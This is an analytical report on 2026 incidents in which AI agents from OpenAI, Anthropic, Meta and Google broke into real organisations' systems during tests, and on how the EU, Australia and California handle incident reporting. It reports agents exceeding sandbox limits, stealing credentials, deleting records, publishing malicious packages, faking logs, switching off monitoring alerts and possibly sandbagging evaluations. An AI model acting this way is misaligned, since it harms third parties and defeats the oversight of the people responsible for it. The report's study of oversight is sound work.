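The 29 days are the hardest to excuse. OpenAI told the government it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But OpenAI could have warned the agency in August that one of its agents had probably entered the portal, and sent the details later. It could even have done so in person, since Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September,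 a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the intrusion by then.

The delay mattered even though the agent had done little damage. Services Australia could still confirm the flaw on 15 September, so it had presumably been open to others all summer. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw within about 10 hours, down from two and a half years in the past. If that is even roughly right, a month is a long time to leave a system's owner unaware of a known weakness.

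Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also called the manner of notification unacceptable. In OpenAI's defence, outsiders normally report software flaws to mailboxes like this one, and the company offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence. But those mailboxes are for people who have found a flaw, and OpenAI's own agent had already used the flaw against a government. The company's e-mail called the matter a "security vulnerability", which may have made it look like a routine tip.

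OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, admitted in October that the company "should have been a lot faster and a lot quicker", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

### Notices to more than 100 organisations

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion during a log review that it began after the Hugging Face breach. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data. AI systems flag suspicious material, which people then examine. OpenAI expects the review to take months.

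By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of what it calls "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, OpenAI says that some cases involved models using internet access in unintended ways or without ideal restrictions, and that the Hugging Face breach is still the most severe it has found. The notices could cover anything from unwanted traffic to a serious intrusion, so the total is not a count of break-ins.

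The size of the review partly excuses the delay. A company that finds dozens of possible incidents at once needs time to sort them, and it would be unfair to expect a full explanation of each within a few days. But OpenAI could have notified the owners of the most sensitive systems first, and a government health portal should have been among them.

OpenAI lets each organisation decide whether to be named publicly, and otherwise publishes only a general account of what it found. This is considerate to the victims, but outsiders cannot work out how long most of them waited to be notified. The Medicare case is an exception largely because Senator Fatima Payman requested the government's correspondence. In November, the government released almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages.

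### Singapore's call for immediate notice

On 13 October, Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could follow events in real time.

Lehane replied two days later that OpenAI would alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred. He did not commit to a deadline and said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. He also said OpenAI supported reporting rules through legislation or regulation, and eventually international standards.

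OpenAI's promise might not have led to earlier notice in the Medicare case. If the company became confident only at the end of its investigation, it could have spent the same 29 days on "validating and investigating" and still kept the promise. The EU Code's lower standard, reasonable suspicion, leaves a company less room to wait.

Lehane pointed out the difficulty that some governments want a deep analysis before they hear from a company, while others want to know as soon as the company does. The Code's initial and later reports would satisfy both, since a government that wants only the analysis can ignore the first report.

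### Australia's 18 recommendations

The Australian government ordered a rapid review of the intrusion and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report by The Guardian, the government will consider six obligations for AI companies:

- maintaining safety controls at every stage of a model's development and deployment;
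- identifying and managing serious risks;
- promptly notifying the government of incidents;
- allowing independent assessments of their models;
- publishing safety frameworks;
- responding to changes in standards and rules.

Press accounts differ on whether Australia has decided to make reporting mandatory. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says that Australia will require companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. UA.News says only that the government will consider mandatory reporting within specified periods, and HeadTopics reports that the government has not decided how long those periods would be. Albanese said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would set out a proper way to notify the government. Dedicated legislation is expected in 2027, so it is too early to say what a company would have to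 report, or how fast.

The proposed duty could cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents involving autonomous agents. If the final rules keep that scope, they would apply to an event like the Medicare intrusion, which did little damage but showed that an agent would break into a government system to finish a research task. The EU's definition of a serious incident would probably exclude it.

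The review also recommended considering criminal penalties. One option is a separate offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable measures to prevent its model from causing harm. This could discourage companies from reporting incidents promptly, because a report may give prosecutors evidence against the company that files it. The government expects to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties, which should help, but it is unclear whether that protection would cover the new offence.

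OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences. HeadTopics says that the agent accessed the data without breaking any current law, but Marles said in September that the incident "definitely" raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. Nobody has tested that question, and the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because it had received no formal report of a crime.

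### Anthropic's four breaches

Anthropic notified its victims much faster once it knew what had happened. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, Anthropic decided to check its own cyber tests. It started on 23 July, halted all cyber tests the same day, and eventually searched 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. It sent notices to all three on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, by which time it had reached two of them.

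Anthropic gave notice three days after discovery, over a weekend, while OpenAI took 29 days. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Anthropic had far fewer records to search and far fewer organisations to contact. Anthropic's case does show that a developer can warn victims before it has finished investigating.

Discovery took much longer. The earliest of the three breaches dated from April, and neither of the organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything. Anthropic conceded that it would have found the problem sooner if it had monitored the tests as they ran.

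The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's systems. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the case Anthropic considered most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, whose infrastructure Mythos 5 then entered. It is unclear whether or when Anthropic contacted the owners of the other 14 systems.

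Anthropic's speed made its first account somewhat less accurate. In July, it described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because, it said, Claude had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew much of that explanation, having concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, neither of which it had mentioned in July.

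An incomplete warning in July was still better for the victims than a complete one in September, because they could change their credentials and look for damage themselves. Leaving out the deleted records is harder to defend. If Anthropic had not yet told the affected company about them privately, the company may have spent weeks with a wrong idea of what it had lost.

Anthropic's first search also missed a breach from January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems during another misconfigured test. The AI agent Anthropic had used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of them. Anthropic found the missing set in August while preparing material for METR, which it had asked to investigate the earlier breaches.

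This incident had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, and said it had notified everyone affected. Anthropic found the breach in August but did not give the day, so the delay before disclosure could be anywhere from nine days to more than five weeks. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

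Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than the terms OpenAI gave for the Hugging Face investigation. METR will have at least eight weeks and can read transcripts from outside the period of the breaches. It can also speak to employees, and Anthropic will let them share confidential information. Anthropic is currently the only source for the dates it has given, but outsiders will be able to check them if METR publishes when staff first knew of each breach.

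### One contractor and four developers

Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability for OpenAI, had built the tests in all four Anthropic cases. It had not known about the open internet access either until Anthropic's review revealed it. It then began to find breaches involving other customers' models.

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. OpenAI published an account on 4 August that leaves unclear when the intrusion took place and who told the site's owner (OpenAI, 2026).

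OpenAI's post also covers a different kind of case, at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute began a cyber test on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on. Three days later, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and it contained the activity within about an hour. It found 19 events in which models had exceeded the test's limits, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. The institute took another six days to tell OpenAI, which published the next day. But because the institute was monitoring its systems during the test, at most 10 days passed between the first event and publication, whereas Anthropic took months just to find its breaches.

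Meta's case is the least documented. The News (2026), carrying a Reuters report, says Meta disclosed on Wednesday 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company after an error by Irregular gave the model internet access. Fortune (2026) credits The Information with breaking the story and says Meta then confirmed it, so Meta may have spoken only because reporters already knew. Mann's report for The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the company's internal systems, which would mean the breach went further than copying data.

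It is unclear when the test took place, when Meta learned of the breach, or when it told the company concerned. Ticong (2026) reports in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* that Meta said it was investigating and would publish more once it had established the facts.

Google was the last of the four to make its breaches public. In May, its Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during one of Irregular's tests. It guessed a password in one case and used credentials it found online in the other two. Irregular alerted Google at the end of July. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026).

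The table sets out what is publicly known about each case.

| Case | Event | Developer learned of it | Those affected learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June (US date) | By 12 August | 10–11 September | Later in September, from Albanese |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | Unclear | 29 July | Apparently by 4 August | 4 August |
| Anthropic, first three breaches | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
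| Anthropic, fourth breach | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Meta, Irregular's test | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August |
| Google, Irregular's test | May | July | By 18 September | 18 September, after press questions |

### Google's reasons for not disclosing

Google may have told the three companies sooner than it told the public. Its vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said that Google had made sure the companies knew what had happened, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. She did not say when. A spokesperson said that Google had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, but it is unclear which authorities or when. If Google told the companies and the authorities in early August, it delayed only in telling the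 public, by about seven weeks.

Google argued that the breaches did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm, and compared them to a "bug bounty" programme, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The first point has some merit, because none of the known facts suggest a serious incident under the AI Act, and a developer that published every harmless mishap might make the important ones harder to notice. The comparison is much weaker, because a company that runs a bug bounty invites people to attack its systems and limits what they may do, whereas these three companies had invited nobody.

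Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, objected that the larger problem was models exceeding their limits and carrying out real attacks. By August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all published similar cases, so anyone relying on published cases to judge how common the problem was would have counted three developers instead of four.

Google also said that Gemini had stopped each time it realised that a system was real, and Adkins concluded that the model had "acted appropriately". The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that the company does not regard the breaches as misalignment. In July, Anthropic had been similarly reassured when an internal research model stopped its attack after recognising a real target. But when Anthropic reran that model from various points in the same episode, the model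 usually kept attacking, and Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky. Gemini stopped in all three cases, which is somewhat better evidence than a single case. Without the transcripts, outsiders can't tell how far Gemini had gone before it stopped, or whether it would stop again.

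## The EU AI Office's first information requests

Outsiders cannot see the transcripts, logs and internal messages that would settle most of the open questions about the 2026 incidents. Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to demand such records from providers of general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests three weeks later, and in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents each company had experienced. The law lets the Office request a great deal of information, but it is much harder for the Office to check the answers.

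### From dialogue to formal request

Article 91 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, allows the AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it sends a request for information. A provider may speak more frankly about a problem it only half understands if it is not yet answering a legal demand, but in a dialogue it also chooses what the office sees.

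A request for information under Article 91 has more force. The Commission, which includes the AI Office, can ask for the documents a provider has drawn up under the Act and any other information it needs to assess compliance. That would include the yearly framework assessment, which Code signatories must write but need not send to the office. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

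The information the office requests has to be necessary for assessing compliance, so a provider could refuse some questions about internal tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers those tests, in which case the provider could say there is no compliance to assess. The office could answer that it has to ask to find out whether the exemption applies. For example, only OpenAI knows whether the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face also helped to build its products. The office's argument seems better, since otherwise a provider could avoid questions about any model by calling it research.

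### Access to the model

If the answers to a request are insufficient, the office can test the model itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* lists this and one other ground for an evaluation: investigating systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In both cases the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

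The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to cover the model's source code and weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and tools to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and can set minimum speeds so that a provider cannot comply with a uselessly slow connection. METR's researchers did not have comparable access at OpenAI.

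The Commission can also make a provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, because a provider that could watch the tests might prepare its next model for them. Switching off the logs does not help if the model recognises that it is being tested, as Astra often seemed to.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It must first consider contracts an expert has had with any provider over at least the past 12 months. This check is sensible, but many of the people best able to test frontier models work for organisations that developers hire. Under the regulation, such contracts are one factor to weigh, so the Commission could still appoint these people and defend its choice if the provider objected.

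### Alerts and corrective measures

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, appointed for two years at a time, according to the European Commission. They include Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code's safety chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority can issue an alert, which must name the provider and give facts and reasons. The Commission can then request information, evaluate the model or order measures. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information if a third of its members agree.

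An alert does not depend on a provider's report, so it is useful when a company has missed or kept quiet about an incident. But the panel's members mostly know only what is public and what the office chooses to share. They held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself. The Commission did not mention an alert in its account of the meeting.

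According to Christoph, the office can use Article 93 to order a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding before it closes the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour.

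Restriction, withdrawal and recall all apply to a model's availability on the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never on sale, so withdrawing it would have had no effect. An order to reduce risk could apply to a developer's internal use of a model, but only if the Act covers that use.

The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including blocking a release, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the Act. A developer about to launch its best model may worry more about such an order than about a fine years later.

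### A worked fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for intentional or negligent conduct at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four grounds: breaking the rules of the Act, failing to answer a request properly, ignoring an ordered measure, and refusing access to a model. Article 101 applies the same limit to all four, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access.

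Suppose that Larkfield, the fictional company whose agent broke into a web-hosting company in January 2027, had told the AI Office nothing until March. In 2028, the Commission finds that this was negligent. The Act refers to turnover in "the preceding financial year", presumably the year before the decision, and Larkfield's turnover in 2027 was €2 billion:

*3% × €2,000 million = €60 million*

This is more than €15 million, so the Commission could fine Larkfield up to €60 million. If Larkfield's turnover had been €300 million, 3% would have been only €9 million, so the maximum would have been €15 million, or 5% of turnover. The fixed amount sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

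Larkfield would have at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing breach the five years start only when the breach ends. The long period is useful because incidents often surface late.

### The requests of 24 August

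The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but the press was already reporting the requests on 26 August, so at least some must have been sent earlier.

The questions came in two sets, one on copyright and training data and the other on security, outside evaluation, and the monitoring of models after release. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people, or AI, from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get and what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations. According to Constantin,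 the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

These are good questions, because outside assurance was the weakest point in the independent gradings and poor monitoring let several of the summer's incidents go unnoticed for months. But as Virkkunen described them, they are more about what companies do than whether it is enough. Some requests may have gone further, since the office has not published them and Mätzler says providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

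It is unclear how many companies received the safety questions. A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*) that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. Euractiv and Mondaq give that number only for the copyright questions. Virkkunen said the safety requests did not go to every provider, because the office had already been in close contact with some. A company that received no request may therefore have already satisfied the office or not have been a priority.

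The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which raises the question of whether companies had to answer them. Mondaq explains that a provider of certain AI *systems* may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading reply. Euractiv says that companies must answer requests about *models*, and that a company that doesn't will get a second request before it risks a fine. Article 101 does not mention this second request. Virkkunen later said that every company had replied, so no company tested whether it had to answer.

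### Why voluntary documents were not enough

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin, who summarised that report without independently verifying its claims, the office found the voluntary documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Commission had at first declined to name any recipients, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported.

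"Insufficient" suggests that the documents left questions open. It does not show that either company hid anything, because a document written for another purpose may not cover what a regulator needs. For instance, OpenAI's public report on Hugging Face does not give the date the company notified the AI Office.

The office also has to send formal requests before it can evaluate a model for compliance. It can do such an evaluation only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, and documents that a company volunteers presumably don't count.

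### The second round

On Friday 6 November, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen revealed this to four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon the following week. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. OpenAI had said that Astra was harder to monitor.

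Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she said the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture, partly because companies sometimes did not know what their AI agents were doing.

Virkkunen made this admission three months after the regulator gained its powers, but it does not prove that anyone broke the reporting rules. The press might have reported an incident first because the company was late, because it had not found the incident itself, or because the incident fell below the Act's threshold. Virkkunen did not specify which cases she meant, though RubyGems is plausibly one of them.

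When ECO asked whether the two companies had reported their incidents to the AI Office as the Act requires, Virkkunen said yes. Her answer is hard to reconcile with her admission unless she meant only that they had reported some incidents. She also said that companies must always report *any* incident, which goes further than the Act's duty to report *serious* ones. Her remark to journalists does not change the Act's definition, but if the office adopts her reading, OpenAI's apparently narrow view of the duty will be harder to defend.

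The request for a count of incidents may be the most useful question the office has asked. Providers report only the incidents they consider serious, so a provider with a narrow view of "serious" can leave others unreported. An incomplete or misleading answer to the office's request is a ground for a fine, even if the original incident needed no report. A provider that had a defensible reason not to report a borderline case therefore takes a risk if it omits that case from the count. The request's effect depends on how the questions define an incident, which is not public.

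### Has a formal proceeding followed?

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had opened formal proceedings against either company or evaluated any of their models. Press reports of an "investigation" don't establish that it had opened proceedings, because the Commission can use its powers to gather information without doing so. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations, which implies that it had not yet opened one.

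According to Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, an open letter urged the EU to move faster and to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The letter came from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell.

Still, a few months without a proceeding is weak evidence of reluctance. Christoph looked at how the Commission enforced the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of the law's duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

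### Checking whether a framework is adequate

To judge a framework, the office can start with the frameworks and model reports that signatories already send it. Someone who understands the threat then has to decide whether the thresholds are in the right place, and the office can draw on its panel for that.

Model access allows a stronger check. Larkfield told the office that its model scored 71% on a virology test, with the next risk tier starting at 80%. Outside evaluators with the same access as Larkfield's staff could rerun the test and try harder to draw out the model's abilities. A score of 83% would put the model in the next tier and disprove Larkfield's case. Another score of 71% would strengthen the case, but a more skilled team might still get a higher score. Tests can therefore show that safeguards are inadequate more easily than they can show that safeguards are adequate.

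In July, the office presented a draft system for scoring external evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should know the field they are testing and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. A scoring system would help the office decide how much weight an outside report deserves, but it would not increase the number of people who can write one.

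Even excellent evaluators would leave two gaps. First, providers choose their own limits for acceptable risk, so the office can judge a limit too lax but has no official figure to compare it with. Second, a model might deliberately do badly on a test. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra doing this, and an outsider with less experience of the model would be unlikely to do better.

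### Checking whether a company followed its framework

Adherence is the easiest claim to check because most of the evidence is dated. The office can compare the dates of tests and approvals with the launch date.

However, the company writes these records, so the office should also inspect the systems they describe. Reviewing paperwork alone would have missed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters on its contractors' platforms. Checking logs of when the filters ran, or entering a few questions the filters should block into a contractor's account, would have revealed the gap quickly.

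Interviews could show what records and logs do not, such as whether a manager pressed someone to sign off early. But Articles 91 to 93 do not expressly allow the office to question a provider's employees. It can send the company written questions, and staff may speak in a structured dialogue if their employer lets them. Employees who want to speak without permission can use the whistleblower tool that the office has launched, according to Mätzler. The tool is probably the office's best chance of learning about a skipped step that nobody recorded.

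Vague commitments, such as Anthropic's to "strongly consider" pausing, are beyond the reach of any of these methods.

### Checking whether a company has reported every incident

The completeness of a company's incident list is the hardest thing for the office to verify, because it has to look for incidents that are not listed. The company's internal record of alerts and suspected incidents, including those it decided not to report and why, is a better starting point than the reports it has filed. Such a record would include the 27 June alert at OpenAI, which staff saw but did not act on.

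The office could then compare the company's list with incidents that other people found independently. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way. Suppose Larkfield's list has 40 incidents on it, and victims, researchers and journalists have separately found ten. Eight of those ten are on Larkfield's list. If Larkfield catches about 80% of its incidents, the true total is around:

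*40 ÷ 0.8 = 50*

Larkfield has therefore probably missed about ten incidents, including the two that outsiders found. The real number is likely higher, because incidents conspicuous enough for outsiders to notice are also easier for Larkfield to find. The estimate is rough, but it doesn't require access to Larkfield's logs.

Reading the logs at random would achieve much less. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts after missing its fourth breach. If officials read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts that the search had cleared and found nothing, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained an incident, but up to 481,000 transcripts could still contain one. The office would do better to test the search by hiding known examples of misbehaviour among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

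Logs can also be wrong, since agents may try to fake them, as some did at OpenAI. The Code's record-keeping rule covers incidents a company knows about, so the logs of an unnoticed incident may be gone by the time the office asks for them.

### Staffing

A small team does all this work. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported Virkkunen's figures of more than 140 staff in the whole office and over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. In July, The Next Web put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. The two team sizes may differ because of different dates or ways of counting.

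In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement, so its figure may be high. But the outside study of the Hugging Face breach alone took three researchers six days on site, and OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity.

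The AI Office has some help. The scientific panel can advise it, and the office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to support its model testing, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Companies that build on other firms' models can report problems directly to the office. The office can also make providers do much of the work by requiring them to search their own logs and explain how they searched them.

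The office's staff still need to be able to judge the answers they receive. The open letter pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing power. Before August, the office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The office can now fine a provider that refuses access, but it still needs enough skilled people to use the access it gets.

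## The laws of California, New York and Illinois

Congress has not agreed on a national law for frontier AI, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. The federal government has relied on voluntary measures and one demand that it calls mandatory but has not backed with a penalty.

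### Who California's law covers and what they must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, and the total includes computing used for later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

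A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. One of the ten is how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

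This is the closest California comes to requiring an adequacy assessment, but it falls well short of one. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A framework might comply even if it lets the chief executive decide alone, without writing down any reasons.

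The company must also review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a review changes nothing, the company doesn't have to record the result or publish its reasons, whereas signatories of the EU Code must write a framework assessment every year.

With each new model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as this report. The fictional Larkfield's 140-page card would probably need few additions, because the law requires summaries of assessments, not an argument that the safeguards are adequate. But companies can no longer skip the report, so xAI would break California law if it released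 Grok 4 today without one, provided that the model exceeded the computing threshold.

Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. California's law is clearer about internal use than the EU's AI Act, because there is disagreement over how far the Act covers models that a company never releases.

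### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The definition of a critical safety incident depends partly on the definition of *catastrophic risk*, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to another California State Assembly analysis.

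A developer must report four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

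The injury in the first and third kinds of incident need not be serious, so a runaway agent that causes one broken finger could be reportable. The theft of a frontier model's weights is not reportable under the first kind if nobody gets hurt, whereas the EU Code gives its signatories five days to report such a theft. SB 53 uses broader wording in its whistleblower protections, where the first kind of incident also includes weight thefts that only damage property.

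### The Medicare intrusion under this definition

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal during testing in June 2026 and retrieved non-public files. California's reporting rule can cover incidents abroad because its definition doesn't limit where the harm must occur. It can also cover incidents during testing, since a developer must report incidents involving any of its frontier models and the state's form must ask whether internal use was involved.

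The harm requirement excludes the intrusion. The first kind of incident doesn't apply, because nobody stole the model's weights. The second would need more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The third fits better, because an agent that breaks into a government system to finish a research task is arguably out of control (SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control"). But it also requires death or injury, and nobody was killed or hurt.

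That leaves the fourth kind, which requires no physical harm. The test asked for research on medicine spending, so it was not designed to elicit deception. However, the agent would have had to deceive OpenAI, not just break into someone else's system, and nothing made public suggests such deception.

So OpenAI almost certainly had no duty to report the intrusion to California. The same would be true if the agent had copied every patient record in the Medicare scheme, unless the damage exceeded $1 billion, someone was physically harmed or the agent deceived OpenAI while doing so. If the agent had instead altered one patient's record, and a doctor had then prescribed the wrong drug and injured the patient, the event could have been reportable.

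A high threshold can be defended because SB 53 is about catastrophes, and an emergency agency that receives hundreds of reports of minor misbehaviour may overlook a serious one. But the legislature also wrote that timely reports should inform authorities of "emerging risks", and a rule that generally requires a report only after an injury does that badly.

The fourth kind could still cover some early warnings. At Hugging Face, for example, some of OpenAI's agents tried to fake their own records. In October, others weakened or switched off monitoring alerts. Either event would qualify only if the agents' methods were deceptive and showed a *materially* increased risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge both points.

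### Deadlines, penalties and what the public will see

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The initial report is much shorter than the EU Code's. It includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may amend it later but doesn't have to.

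Members of the public can also file reports. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. This could help outside researchers like those who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, although such an event would probably fall outside the definition.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That would be well under 0.1% of Larkfield's €2 billion turnover, compared with up to 3% in the EU. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but owes no penalty under that clause.

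It is unclear whether anyone has filed a report. Cal OES's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a confidential reporting portal but gives no count, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Few of the incidents of 2026 fit the definition, so the total could easily be zero even if every developer has followed the rules.

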